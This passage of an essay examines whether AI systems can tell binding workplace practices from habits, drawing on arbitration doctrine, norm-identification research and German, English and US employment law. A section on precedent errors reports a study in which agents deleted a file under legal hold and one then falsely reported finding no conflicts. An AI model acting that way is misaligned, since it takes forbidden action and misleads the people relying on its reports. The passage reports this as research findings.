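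Knowledge is even harder to prove, because it belongs to particular people. *GroupMemBench*, which presents a test of AI memory in group conversations, argues that existing tests do not measure whether a system can track what each speaker believes. The evidence is also scattered across tools, so Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues built a separate test, *Memtrack*, that covers codebases, ticketing systems and messages together. Access logs can show that a steward could have seen a practice, which bears on Mittenthal's "should have known", but they cannot show that a steward who opened a spreadsheet noticed column M.

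### Why acceptance leaves so little trace

An organization's software adds an entry each time people follow a practice, whether or not they think they are committed to it. Thirty years of 8:00 shift starts would produce about 7,500 entries. From these, a model could infer with near certainty that the pattern exists, but it would have no more evidence of acceptance than the first few hundred entries provided. Someone who had only the Cleveland fire department's schedules, for example, would have seen three decades of arrowing but none of the union's attempts to ban it.

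In earlier cases, a few rather dull documents, such as the manager's grievance answer at Genesis and the trustees' forms in Detroit, settled whether a practice had been accepted. They were valuable because someone with authority had used them to tell the other side, or everyone, how things worked. An AI searching a logged history should give one such document more weight than a thousand routine entries. Inferring a commitment from the routine entries is a separate and harder task.

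The absence of recorded objections is often the only other evidence, and its value depends on how likely an objection was to be recorded and preserved. If that probability is *d*, finding no record is 1/(1 − *d*) times as likely when nobody objected as when somebody did. Where a union files grievances readily and both sides keep them, *d* might be 90 percent, so an empty file would favor "no objection" by ten to one. Where people mostly complain to a supervisor in person, *d* might be 20 percent and the ratio only 1.25, which is very weak evidence. Even if the records could establish that nobody objected, they would not explain why.

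The employer's records also tend to favor the employer's account. The company owns the payroll system, the ticketing system and usually the chat. The union's notes, its members' private messages and the steward's memory are elsewhere, and the union may have good reason not to share them with the employer's software. Shulman's witnesses were one-sided too, but an arbitrator could hear both of them. A model that reads only company systems gets a detailed but one-sided record. Relying on that record can also hurt management, for example if the payroll log shows every payment but nobody wrote down a manager's spoken warning that the payments were a temporary favor.

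Deletion makes matters worse when different records disappear at different rates. If a company keeps payroll data for ten years and chat for one, its records will show ten years of steady conduct and at most one year of argument about it. If employees protested in year three and again last month, they will appear to have accepted the practice for nine years and then suddenly changed their minds. A simple remedy is to count people as silent only for the period in which the places where they would have complained still have their records, which is one year in this example.

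Some of the most important conversations are never recorded. Forrester observes that people often settle pricing exceptions, credit overrides and readings of a regulation by phone or in a hallway, and that context graphs will have the least data where many of the most valuable decisions happen. People behave differently when they know a record will last, so recording everything may not solve the problem. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* warns that employees may stop reporting failures if the reports are permanent and carry their names.

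The paper shows how unreported problems could mislead a system that watches for exceptions to a rule. If each case has a probability *p* of revealing a consideration that the rule omits, the chance that *T* cases in a row reveal nothing is (1 − *p*)^*T*. After 300 uneventful cases, one could be 95 percent confident that *p* was below 1 percent, provided that the cases were independent, conditions stayed the same and people reported what went wrong. If people have stopped reporting, the calculation is worthless, and the paper calls the result "silence-induced false stability". Objections to a practice can go unrecorded in the same way. Workers who learn that an AI reads the team channel may take their complaints to a private group, and the company's records will then show a practice that everyone seems to accept.

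## Can AI systems tell a binding practice from a habit?

At the end of his 1961 paper, Mittenthal said he thought an IBM computer might someday write a paper like his, but he doubted that one would ever show the "good judgment" arbitrators had shown in complex grievances. Current language models can write a competent survey of arbitration awards. Their judgment is harder to assess, because Mittenthal also believed that arbitrators decide hard cases based on their view of each case's peculiar circumstances, not on any theory.

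One of the more tractable parts of deciding whether a practice is binding is inferring what people regarded as required from what they did and how they reacted when someone did otherwise. Computer scientists have studied this inference for years and call it norm identification.

### Inferring rules from conduct and reactions

In the usual setup, a software agent enters a society whose rules nobody has explained. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2013) gives the example of a driver who knows every route between two towns but not that the police strictly enforce the speed limit on one road. The driver could learn this by seeing other people get fined. But if nearly everyone obeys the limit, a method that learns only from punishment will learn very little, because there are few fines to see.

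Oren and Meneguzzi look at what people avoid. Their program works out what someone is trying to achieve, generates the other ways of achieving it, and notes which of these nobody ever uses, since those may be forbidden. The basic version assumes perfect obedience, so a single violation makes it discard a real prohibition. It also has trouble with things people avoid for other reasons. If a plant never schedules repairs on Mondays because its parts supplier is closed, the program could conclude that Monday repairs are against the rules.

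In 2016, Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, combined the two kinds of evidence. For each possible norm, they compare the hypothesis that it exists with the hypothesis that there are no norms, and update the odds after every observation:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | norm) / P(evidence | no norm)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Evidence that is twice as probable if the norm exists as if it doesn't doubles the odds, and evidence that is equally probable either way leaves them unchanged. Candidate norms often overlap and nobody can list them all, but with odds, any one of them can be compared with "no norm". *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) uses the same rule to update beliefs and adds a model of what each agent wants for itself.

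Reactions are better evidence of a norm when people react reliably. In the simulations by Cranefield and colleagues, agents notice 99 percent of violations, sanction 99 percent of those they notice, and punish one another for unrelated reasons 1 percent of the time. An act therefore draws a sanction with probability 0.98 if a norm forbids it and 0.01 if none does. One sanction multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 98, and one unpunished act divides them by about 50. Hardly any workplace enforces its customs so reliably, so both factors would have to be much smaller for a real plant.

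Even with such strong signals, only about 60 percent of the learner's plans complied with the true norms. Two earlier methods, which each used one kind of evidence, did far worse. After 20 observations, they had inferred so many false norms that they rejected nearly all the behavior the true norms allowed.

### Forty Fridays

Suppose a maintenance crew has gone home an hour early with full pay on 38 of the last 40 Fridays. On the other two, the supervisor made them stay. The collective agreement doesn't mention early departures. Does the plant owe the crew the paid hour off, or is giving it only a habit?

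The 38 early departures don't help distinguish a binding practice from a habit. A supervisor could have allowed them out of an easygoing habit, or could have felt obliged to allow them and twice broken that obligation. If an early departure has probability 0.95 under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio for each such Friday is 0.95/0.95 = 1, so even 400 of them would leave the odds unchanged.

The two refusals are more useful because the hypotheses predict different reactions to them. Suppose a crew files a grievance with probability 0.6 when it loses something it is owed, since people sometimes let a breach pass, and with probability 0.05 when it loses a favor. If both refusals drew grievances, the likelihood ratio is (0.6/0.05)², or 144. If only one in ten of the plant's regular ways of working is an obligation, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and the posterior odds are 144/9, or 16 to 1 in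 favor of an obligation.

If neither refusal drew a protest, the ratio is (0.4/0.95)², about 0.18, and the odds fall to about 1 to 51.

| Refusals that drew a grievance | Likelihood ratio | Odds of an obligation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 144 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| One | 5.1 | 1 to 1.8 | 36% |
| Neither | 0.18 | 1 to 51 | 2% |

All three rows describe the same 40 Fridays. Whether the practice is binding depends almost entirely on what happened after two of them, so a missing grievance file could mislead an AI system more than a year of missing schedules would.

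Squaring the ratio assumes that the two grievances are independent. If the steward copied the first one and changed the date, the second adds almost no evidence, the ratio is closer to 12, and the odds are only 4 to 3. The figure of 0.05 also assumes that the union rarely complains about lost favors. If the union files a grievance 40 percent of the time it loses a favor, the ratio for two grievances drops to (0.6/0.4)², or 2.25, and the odds to 1 to 4. An AI with access to the grievance files could estimate this rate from how the union reacted to losing other things that were plainly favors.

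The word "obligation" raises a more basic problem, because Shulman's test requires both sides to agree. Two grievances are good evidence that the crew and its union thought the plant owed them the hour, but much weaker evidence of what the plant thought. The 16 to 1 odds are therefore only the odds that one side treats the custom as binding.

The company's side needs its own calculation, which can start with its answers to the grievances. Suppose it paid the crew for the lost hour both times. A company that accepts the obligation might pay each grievance with probability 0.7, and one that doesn't might still pay with probability 0.2 to keep the peace. Two payments then give a likelihood ratio of (0.7/0.2)², about 12. Two denials would give (0.3/0.8)², about 0.14.

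### Conduct that costs something

Ordinary Fridays couldn't distinguish a binding practice from a habit because both hypotheses predicted them equally well, but other Fridays may be more informative. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's approach, an agent suspects a norm when it sees others act against their own interests. For example, a hungry person who avoids an apple orchard is probably respecting a rule about who owns the apples.

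This gives routine conduct some evidential value. Suppose four of the 38 early departures came during rush orders, when keeping the crew would have saved the plant a late-delivery penalty. Managers might let the crew go with probability 0.9 if they thought they were bound, and with probability 0.4 if they thought they were free to refuse, allowing for kindness and inattention. Together, the four Fridays give a likelihood ratio of (0.9/0.4)⁴, or about 26, while the other 34 still contribute nothing. The four Fridays are also evidence about the employer, whose acceptance is the one in doubt. An AI would find this evidence only if it knew to match the shift schedule against the order book.

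Some habits still look like rules under this approach. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan had a learner watch three experienced agents follow five norms, out of 68 that the learner considered possible. After 300 steps, it had recognized 83 percent of the real norms on average, but only 32 percent of the rules it had accepted were real. When the agents followed just one norm, the share of accepted rules that were real was 6 percent.

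Some of the false rules came from situations that never arose. The agents were required to clean a river and did so regularly, so it never got very dirty. The learner inferred that moving around was forbidden when the river was more than 55 percent polluted, because it had no examples of anyone doing so. Mittenthal's department X is a similar case, because nobody had ever assigned the extra work in a 32-hour week. Other false rules overlapped with true ones. For example, "leave early on Fridays" and "leave early before any day off" lead to the same behavior until a holiday falls on a Wednesday.

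The learner also missed a real obligation. Farmers owed apples to the agents who cleaned the river, but delivering them meant running after a cleaner, and the farmers often failed to do it in time. The learner treated these failures as evidence against the obligation, and its confidence in the norm was still only 0.4 at the end. An AI counting call sheets at Genesis could make the same mistake if supervisors tried to call workers in the proper order but couldn't reach them.

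In these experiments no agent sanctioned another, and the learner assumed from the start that everyone might share one set of norms. That assumption let it learn in hundreds of steps what some other methods need millions to learn. But an arbitrator has to decide whether both sides share the norm, and a program that starts from that assumption will find mutuality too easily.

The assumption can even create norms. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together with no experienced agents to copy, the learners watched one another, tentatively followed rules that might exist, and converged on a shared set. Many of these rules served no purpose. A company whose AI agents learn from one another's logs could acquire practices this way that no person had agreed to.

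### From simulations to records

In *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020) applied the Bayesian method to records of real events, using a year of machine-coded news reports about dealings between governments. They grouped the reports into 513,906 sequences of related events and tested 1,640 possible norms, such as an obligation to respond to one kind of act with another. They counted disapproval, rejection and reduced relations as sanctions.

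Their comparison is useful for past practice. The alternative to a norm was a detailed statistical model of habit, trained to predict each event from the events before it. A candidate norm gained support only if it explained the sequences better than that model did. The model with norms fit the data significantly better, but this doesn't prove that governments recognized any particular norm. A rejection in diplomacy may also be a bargaining move instead of a reproach. Grievances have the same ambiguity, since a union may file one to gain leverage.

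Language models can read the records without anyone first coding each event by hand, but they have to distinguish descriptive norms from injunctive ones. A descriptive norm is what most people do, such as shaking hands on meeting, and an injunctive norm is what people think they ought to do, such as not smoking indoors. Telling a binding past practice from a habit depends mostly on this distinction. Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, built a simulated town whose inhabitants used a language model to pick up norms from conversation and observation. The model sometimes assigned a norm to the wrong type, so the researchers added a step to check the label.

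Researchers can also confuse the two. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) criticizes studies in which researchers treat the fact that a group of AI agents came to behave alike as proof of a norm. Different social processes can lead to the same behavior, as Mittenthal's paid lunches and 8:00 starts illustrate.

### What current models learn from other people's mistakes

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether current models can learn a norm they could not already know. A language model controls a newcomer who has to run errands in a simulated café, shop or post office with several other agents. The place has one hidden rule, such as which door to leave by, which direction to walk in or what shape the queue should take. The 50 rules are arbitrary so that a model can't succeed by remembering how cafés normally work. Agents are physically able to break the rule, but any that do get a red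 X that everyone can see.

The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. The researchers then freeze its belief about the rule and give it new errands, some in a different building. They designed every new errand so that the shortest path would break the rule. The strongest of seven language models completed its errands without a violation in 55.3 percent of episodes.

The models could sometimes correct themselves after receiving an X. They had much more trouble learning from X's that other agents received, or from watching others comply, and training did little to improve this. This weakness matters for an AI asked to identify practices, because it would normally read about disputes in which it took no part and would have to learn entirely from what happened to other people.

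NormGym is easier than a workplace in one respect, because every violation brings an immediate, public sanction, and a single unpunished move rules out any norm against it. In a workplace, grievances arrive days later, if at all, and may concern several things at once. But NormGym is also harder, because its rules are arbitrary. Customs in a real plant usually have reasons, and models could use what they have read about subjects such as overtime to recognize them. The 55.3 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often models would recognize a practice in a workplace.

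*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, in which AI agents discuss difficult exam questions. The established members share their reasoning only with newcomers whose messages follow a hidden norm. One norm is to replace "because" with the invented word "brimble". A newcomer that doesn't comply receives the reply "No response." and has to answer alone. Remembering the last ten discussions was not enough to learn the norms, even for an agent using a leading Claude model. Components designed to infer norms helped, but unevenly.

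The researchers then gave the established members some personal quirks that nobody enforced. In one case, the only real norm was to include a certain symbol, but the members also happened to use a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer wrote that the norm required all four and invented functions for them, such as marking paragraphs. The better a system followed the true norm, the more quirks it copied. Systems designed to attend to sanctions copied fewer quirks but still copied some, and systems that lost something by copying did not stop either.

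If the Friday crew also always left by the north gate and hung up its tools in the same order, a model with this fault would report three practices. A person would probably see at once that only one of them had ever caused a protest when somebody interfered with it. Wynn and colleagues point out that children also copy unnecessary actions, but they do so because they take the actions to be norms, and they copy less when they can see another explanation.

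Models seem to be better at extracting skills than obligations from recorded conduct. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o conversations in which novice and expert tutors responded to children's arithmetic mistakes, and had it write down the steps the experts seemed to follow. Novices who studied these steps came closer to the experts' performance than novices who studied steps experts had described in interviews.

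The success is real, but the steps can be judged by whether they improve tutoring, whatever the experts had in mind. Results don't show whether a practice is binding. A binding practice may produce poor results, as with the oversized crews in the steel mills, and an excellent way of working may bind nobody. An AI that had learned to find what works could therefore be quite bad at finding what people owe one another.

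### When a correct exception spreads

An AI that has identified a rule and correctly allowed an exception to it must still avoid applying that exception where it doesn't belong. Tian, Wang and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models, all small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and found that allowing one correct exception made the models more likely to allow a wrong one (*Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, 2026).

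In one task, the agent works through ten files that another system has asked it to delete. The seventh is under a legal hold, which requires the company to preserve it, so deleting it is a violation. The researchers ran two versions of the task that differed only in the third file. In one version it was an ordinary file, and in the other the legal department had lifted a legal hold on it, so deleting it was correct. Other tasks involved refunds above an approval limit and software packages that were still in use.

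An agent that judged each item on its own facts would treat the seventh file the same way in both versions. None of the 13 models quite did, although for the least affected ones the difference was small enough to be chance. The share of runs without a violation fell from 94.5 to 47.1 percent for Nemotron-3.5, the worst case, but only from 100 to 98.9 percent for Qwen3.8-27B, so the failure isn't inherent in using a language model, or even a small one. Most of the tests ran with the models' extended reasoning turned off, but four models showed the same tendency with it on in a telephone-company task.

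The researchers also looked for the cause by editing the agent's history. When they changed its deletion of the third file to a skip, it became more likely to skip the seventh. The same change to an ordinary file had only about a fifth of the effect. Violations in the refund task also became more common as the permitted and forbidden refunds became more similar in amount. Most of the models questioned about a wrongful release described the item as allowed. One agent deleted a file still on hold, then reported that it had found no conflicts and cited the legal department's release of the other file.

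The agent seems to have misjudged the scope of the precedent. The legal department had released one file, and the agent acted as if the department had released files of that kind in general. In Mittenthal's terms, the agent made the precedent broader than the circumstances it arose from. A human manager can make the same mistake by approving one late expense claim because the employee was in the hospital, and then approving the next because "we accepted a late one last week".

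The most effective simple remedy supports this reading. When the researchers wrote each item's current status beside it, at least 87% of the effect disappeared in every model they tested. The agents could apply the rule once the decisive difference was explicit. As Tian and colleagues acknowledge, this gives the model the answer, so it does more to locate the problem than to solve it. In a past-practice dispute, there may be no status to write down. Nobody labels a Friday "early departure owed" or "early departure as a favor", and the two sides may disagree about which facts were decisive.

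To fix this, the researchers trained the models on conversations that contained both a permitted item and a similar forbidden one, using decisions from a model that handled such pairs well. This brought the safe rate to nearly 100 percent in all 11 models they trained. When they left the permitted item out of the training, one model violated the rule more often than before. Besides many correct refusals, a model apparently also needs to see an exception granted and then not extended to the similar forbidden item.

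Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), handles exceptions more explicitly. It proposes an algorithm that extracts from data the reasons that suspend a norm in a given context, and the further reasons that bring it back into force. For the Friday crew, a rush order might suspend the early departure, and a second crew available to cover the work might restore it. Someone could dispute a stated reason much more easily than a tendency encoded in a model's weights.

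The same danger exists over longer periods. Tian and colleagues cite work by Liang and others, also from 2026, in which the notes an agent kept after harmless sessions turned a one-time permission into a standing rule. An organization that used such notes as evidence of its practices would treat a favor as a commitment because of a bad summary.

### Models as readers of contracts and precedent

An arbitrator also has to interpret the agreement and decide what earlier rulings require. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, compared GPT-4o with 31 U.S. federal judges on a similar task. They gave the model a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that the judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

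GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, the opposite of the judges. Law students in the earlier experiment had behaved like the model. Better prompts did little to make the model act more like the judges. Posner and Saran concluded that GPT-4o was a formalist, a judge who applies the rules and ignores everything else.

GPT-4o is now an old model, so the experiment shows more about a style of deciding than about what current models can do. That style would have mixed results in past practice cases. A formalist wouldn't treat the workers' poverty as a reason to enforce the turkey practice, and most arbitrators would approve. But following precedent doesn't always settle a case. In the Cleveland case, O'Connor and Grendell both followed precedent and applied the same test to the same thirty years, but they disagreed about what the union's silence and its later proposals meant.

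Models may also be inconsistent. In *Not Ready for the Bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) found that changing the format of a question about a legal text could completely change a model's interpretation of the text. The models' answers also correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. Newer models may well be more consistent, and this is easy to check in any particular case. In the overtime example, the employer would ask whether "day" means a calendar day, and the union would ask whether it means a work day. If a model says yes to both, neither answer is reliable.

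### A test built from past-practice disputes

None of these experiments posed an actual past-practice dispute, in which a model would have to find the conduct, decide whether it amounted to a practice, and say whether it was binding. Giving models the facts of published awards and checking whether they reach the same results would not test this well, because a model may have read those awards in training. Arbitrators also write up the facts after reaching a conclusion and naturally include the ones that support it, so predicting the outcome from such a summary is much easier than deciding the case.

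A better test would use newly written case files about invented workplaces, containing raw schedules, messages, grievances and bargaining notes. The files would come in pairs that differed in one fact. In one version of the Friday file, the company pays the crew after each of two grievances, and in the other it denies both. Another pair might differ only in whether the plant manager or just the crew's supervisor knew about the early departures. A program that judged only by how often a practice was repeated would give both files in a pair the same answer, so it would get at least one wrong whenever the differing fact should change the result.

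Some pairs should differ in a fact that doesn't matter. Doubling the number of ordinary Fridays or changing the workers' names should barely affect the answer. The experiments on norms suggest other useful tests. Files could contain harmless routines, like the crew's use of the north gate, to see whether a model reports them as obligations. A case with a clearly binding practice could come just before a similar case without one, to see whether the first answer affects the second. Some files should leave out essential evidence, such as the union's records, so that the best answer is that the evidence is inconclusive.

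The test would have to score each step separately, because a model can reach the right result for a bad reason. *SCENE* (2026), a test in which a model joins a group chat with a hidden norm, similarly measures whether the model infers the norm, recognizes that others have reproached it, and then changes its behavior. For past practice, the model would have to determine what the practice was, how far it reached, who had accepted it, and how it affected the written agreement. A model that was good at identifying the practice and its reach but bad at determining who had accepted it could still assist an arbitrator.

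The correct answers would have to come from arbitrators, who don't always agree. Suppose ten of them decide the same file independently and seven find the practice binding. A model that gives a probability of 70 percent matches that split, while one that gives 95 percent is overconfident, even though most of the arbitrators found the practice binding. The Brier score averages the squared gap between the model's probability and each ruling (1 for binding, 0 for not), so lower is better. The first model scores 0.21 and the second 0.27.

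Arbitrators could take the same test by predicting their colleagues' rulings. If a model predicted the panel's rulings on unpublished files better than the panel's members did, it would be hard to keep arguing that it lacked their judgment about written evidence. Mittenthal might still object that he had meant something more, since an arbitrator also watches the witnesses and decides whom to believe. The panel might also split five to five on the Thanksgiving turkey, where he expected serious disagreement. Predicting that split would show that a model understood arbitrators, but it would not settle whether the employer had to buy the turkeys.

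## Does the doctrine work without a union or a neutral arbitrator?

Mittenthal wrote about workplaces with an employer, a union, a text they had negotiated and an arbitrator they had both chosen. Most workplaces have only the employer. In the United States, only about 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to a union. Without a union, the employer usually writes the handbook alone, and if an AI agent concludes that a custom is binding, the managers who deployed it will probably be the first to hear.

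A custom can bind an employer even without a union or a neutral arbitrator. Courts in several countries enforce practices through each worker's employment contract, so they have had to find a substitute for a union's agreement.

### A breakfast break in Germany

For many years, the workshop employees of a German public transport company took a paid 15-minute breakfast break during working hours. In September 2018 the company and its works council, a body elected by the employees and separate from any union, agreed to end the break immediately as part of a restructuring. A workshop foreman stopped taking the break and sued to have the lost minutes credited to his working-time account. By 2023 they came to 184.5 hours.

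He relied on *betriebliche Übung* (roughly, "workplace practice"). The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *1 AZR 120/24* (2025), a decision of Germany's highest labor court, restates the rule. If an employer regularly repeats conduct from which employees can conclude that it means to give them a benefit permanently, the law treats the conduct as an offer. The employees normally accept the offer tacitly, and the benefit becomes part of their contracts. The test is whether they had to understand, in good faith and considering all the circumstances, that the employer wanted to bind itself, regardless of whether it actually did.

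As a rule of thumb, an employer that pays a yearly benefit such as a Christmas bonus three times without reservation becomes obliged to keep paying it. The employer can generally avoid the obligation by saying each time that the payment is voluntary and creates no claim for the future. Under this rule, the company that announced every November that the turkey was for that year only would not have to keep giving turkeys, but one that handed them out for three years without comment might.

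The court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the foreman had a right to his break, with instructions that largely removed the company's defenses based on written agreements. His contract required any change to be in writing, including a waiver of that requirement. The court thought this clause was probably void as a standard-form term, because it could mislead employees into thinking that a valid oral agreement gave them no rights. The collective agreement also required writing, but only for side agreements, and the duty to work is not a side matter. The deal with the works council failed because the collective agreement already regulated paid time off, and German law generally reserves such subjects for unions and employers.

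This company had a collective agreement, but the foreman's claim did not come from it. Any right he has belongs to him individually, and he could have made much the same claim at a company with no union.

The court treats the writing clause very differently from how American arbitrators treat an integration clause, such as General Electric's. I think who wrote the text justifies the difference.

Negotiators for General Electric's union had agreed to that clause and could have asked for something in return, while the foreman had only signed a form. Shulman's worry about upsetting a hard-fought bargain is much weaker when the terms were never negotiated.

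### What English employees would have understood

Park Cakes, an English bakery company, made four section managers redundant in spring 2009. According to Thompsons, the law firm that represented them, the managers claimed redundancy pay above the legal minimum because the company had paid it over many years whenever it cut jobs. In *Park Cakes v Shumba* (2013), the Court of Appeal asked what the employees should reasonably have understood from the company's words and conduct. Under the guidance quoted by Employment Law Worldview, a legal blog, a tribunal must consider all the circumstances that the employees knew or should have known.

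The number of payments matters, and so does the period they cover, which Macfarlanes, another law firm, lists first among the factors. A tribunal also looks at whether the amounts were consistent, how widely the employer publicized them, whether it described them as discretionary, and what the written contract provides. The employee must prove that the employer was obliged to pay, and fails if the payments could equally have been discretionary. A similar question of obligation or discretion seems to distinguish Mittenthal's paid lunches from his 8:00 starts.

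Jones Day's *Enhanced Redundancy Package Based on Custom and Practice* (2013) explains that the court sent the managers' claim to a fresh tribunal because the first had not adequately explained its findings on how far the company had publicized the policy. Other employees have lost outright under the same test. In *Thomas v FW Farnsworth* (2021), the Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld the rejection of a similar claim by workers who had received only the statutory payments.

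Employees did win in *CSC Computer Sciences Ltd v McAlinden & Ors* (2013), a Court of Appeal case. CSC had taken over about 200 workers from another company in 2000. Their contracts provided for an annual pay review but did not tie raises to inflation. But CSC's managers believed that these workers had a contractual right to a raise at least equal to inflation, and they paid it from 2001 to 2007, even when it put them over budget. An HR adviser emailed one worker that moving to a CSC contract would mean giving up "a guaranteed RPI pay rise" (RPI is a British measure of inflation).

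In 2008 CSC negotiated a smaller raise with a union, Prospect. Both sides had overlooked that Prospect did not represent these workers, so the agreement had no effect on them. The workers did not protest that year, but when CSC gave them a 3 percent raise in 2010 against inflation of 3.9 percent, 23 of them eventually sued.

The tribunal could not determine whether the original right had ever existed. CSC argued that a mistaken belief could not create a new one. The Court of Appeal answered that CSC's private understanding was irrelevant, and that people had a right because CSC's communications had given them the impression that they did.

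### Paying because one thinks one must

German law seems to give the opposite answer to CSC's argument. Betriebs-Berater (2025), a German law journal, summarizes a decision that the Bundesarbeitsgericht issued the day after the breakfast case. Under that decision, no workplace practice arises if employees can recognize that the employer is trying to perform a duty it believes, even wrongly, that it already has on another legal basis. CSC's email had referred to the worker's "current ITS contract", which suggests that CSC believed it had such a duty. In Germany, the 23 workers might have had to prove the original right, for which the English tribunal had found insufficient evidence.

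Each rule has a sensible reason. The German rule makes sense because an employer who pays what it thinks it already owes is not offering a new benefit. But workers who hear for years that a raise is guaranteed will plan around it, and they can't easily check whether their employer has read its own contracts correctly.

An AI that looks for signs that managers felt bound would therefore also have to find out what they thought bound them, and whether the workers could tell. The Friday crew's supervisors let the crew leave during rush orders despite the disruption, which was evidence of an obligation. In England, this evidence would help the crew if its members could tell that the supervisors felt obliged. In Germany, it could hurt the crew if the supervisors were visibly following a clause they had misread.

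### American implied contracts

In the United States, a worker without a union can argue that the employer's conduct created an implied contract. This claim is difficult because most such workers are employed at will, meaning that either side can end the employment at any time for any lawful reason.

California's law is comparatively favorable to employees. In *Guz v. Bechtel National* (2000), its Supreme Court heard the case of a man Bechtel had dismissed after more than twenty years of raises and promotions. Evidence of an implied promise of job security includes the employer's policies and practices, the employee's length of service, any assurances of continued employment, and industry practice. But the court held that long and successful service is not enough by itself. It also noted that courts had generally refused to let an implied understanding override an at-will clause in a contract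 the employee had signed.

Even an established policy may be easy to end. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell*, decided the same year, the court held that an employer could end a job-security policy of indefinite duration if it did so after a reasonable time, gave reasonable notice, and didn't take away vested benefits.

If Judsen had had no union, in most states it could have announced that wash-up pay would end the following Monday, and workers would normally have accepted the change by staying. They might have recovered pay for work they had already done, but they probably could not have restored the practice.

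### What replaces the other side's agreement

| Setting | Evidence that the employer is committed | Workers' acceptance | Usual way for the employer to end the practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor arbitration | Agreement with the union, stated or inferred from conduct | The union's agreement, stated or inferred | Notice to the union in negotiations |
| Germany | What employees had to understand from a repeated benefit | Normally tacit | The employee's agreement, with limited exceptions |
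| England | What employees would reasonably have understood from words and conduct | Rarely in dispute for a benefit | The employee's agreement, with limited exceptions |
| U.S. implied contract | Policies, assurances and conduct, read with any at-will clause | Often inferred from continuing to work | Often reasonable notice |

Instead of mutuality, Germany and England rely on what the people receiving a benefit reasonably understand. This works for a paid break, which workers can be expected to accept, but it would not work for a practice that burdens them, like Cleveland's arrowing. The German doctrine, *betriebliche Übung*, covers only benefits, so an employer cannot use it to impose night work through repetition. The American doctrine also lets an employer hold a union to a practice, and that half has no real equivalent in either country.

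In another respect these rules are stricter on employers than arbitrators are. An individual employment contract usually has no expiry date, so the employer has no renewal at which to repudiate a practice. A benefit that an American company could end at the next negotiation may last in Germany until each employee agrees to give it up.

The change of test also changes which records an AI should read. Under Shulman's test, a private memo in which managers called the paid break a favor would be some evidence that they had never agreed to it. Under the German and English tests, the memo is irrelevant unless employees knew of it or its contents otherwise reached them. CSC's internal briefing for managers counted partly because it set out what they should tell workers who asked. An AI with access to every record would need to sort documents by who had seen them, or it would give weight to intentions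 employees could not have known.

An AI that an employer uses to identify its existing obligations might even create new ones. If CSC had used a chatbot instead of an HR adviser, and the chatbot had told workers for seven years that their raises were guaranteed, a tribunal applying the English test could well have treated those messages as the company's own statements.

### An AI that works for one side

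Where the law supplies a test, the best argument for letting an employer's AI apply it is that the realistic alternative is often worse. An employee without a union who loses a paid hour usually has no arbitrator to turn to, and a lawsuit would cost far more than the hour's pay. The decision falls to a manager who remembers part of the history and has a budget to protect. An AI could read the payroll records and messages in an afternoon, apply one test to every department, and give reasons that others could check, all at a low enough cost to use for a dispute over fifteen minutes' pay.

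Labor arbitrators depend on both sides for work, and unions stop agreeing to appoint one who always favors employers. With an AI, the employer alone selects the model, writes its instructions, decides which records it can read, and can replace it if its findings become expensive. This control can bias the findings even if no one acts in bad faith. An AI told to look for unrecorded liabilities will search differently from one told to help employees learn what they are owed.

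Employees also get no hearing. One of the National Academy of Arbitrators' *Advisory Opinions*, issued in 2020 to interpret the profession's code of ethics, forbids arbitrators to investigate the facts of a case independently, on the internet or otherwise. They must decide on the evidence presented to them. An AI that searches a company's chat for signs of a practice does what this opinion prohibits. Even a skilled search can be unfair, because people cannot answer evidence they have not seen. For example, the AI might find a message in which the Friday crew's supervisor called the early departure "my treat". If the crew saw the message, they might be able to explain that the phrase was a running joke, or produce text messages in which he had promised the hour.

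The AI's finding is also not binding. A court will normally enforce an arbitrator's award against the losing side, but an employer can ignore its own software. If the employer announces only the findings that save it money, employees will get a distorted picture even if every finding is correct. A finding against the employer's interest therefore deserves more trust than one in its favor, much as the Genesis manager's written answer was convincing because it helped the union.

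A more capable model would not remove these objections, because they concern the arrangement under which it is used. The same model could act as a neutral if the employer and employees had both chosen it, agreed on the records it would read, and been able to respond to its findings. The American Arbitration Association, a large provider of arbitration services, makes a similar distinction in *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* between its tool for resolving a dispute and its tool for a party's "strategic evaluation" of one. The second tool, the Resolution Simulator, produces a non-binding outcome from a single party's submission, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). An employer's AI that looks for practices is in the same position as the simulator. It can warn a company that it would probably lose, but the employees have no reason to accept its answer as a ruling.

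### How labor arbitrators regard AI

Katz and Gough (2025), in *Generative AI and the National Academy of Arbitrators*, surveyed 219 of the Academy's members in the fall and winter of 2024. Only 13 percent said they had used generative AI in their work as neutrals, or 17 percent on a differently worded question. Of those who gave a first reaction to the idea, 28 percent rejected it outright, 25 percent were optimistic or accepted it with conditions, and most of the rest cited ethics, unfamiliarity or approaching retirement.

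The most common ethical concern was false information, which 78 percent selected. Bias came next at 63 percent, followed by privacy and accountability at 61 percent each. Among arbitrators who had not used AI, 61 percent thought they were extremely unlikely ever to use it for this work, and 9 percent thought they were at least somewhat likely to.

Those who did use it mostly did so for supporting tasks. Forty-six percent had searched documents with it and 33 percent had summarized briefs or case law, but only 4 percent had drafted decisions. The percentages fit a group of about 24 people, in which 4 percent is one arbitrator.

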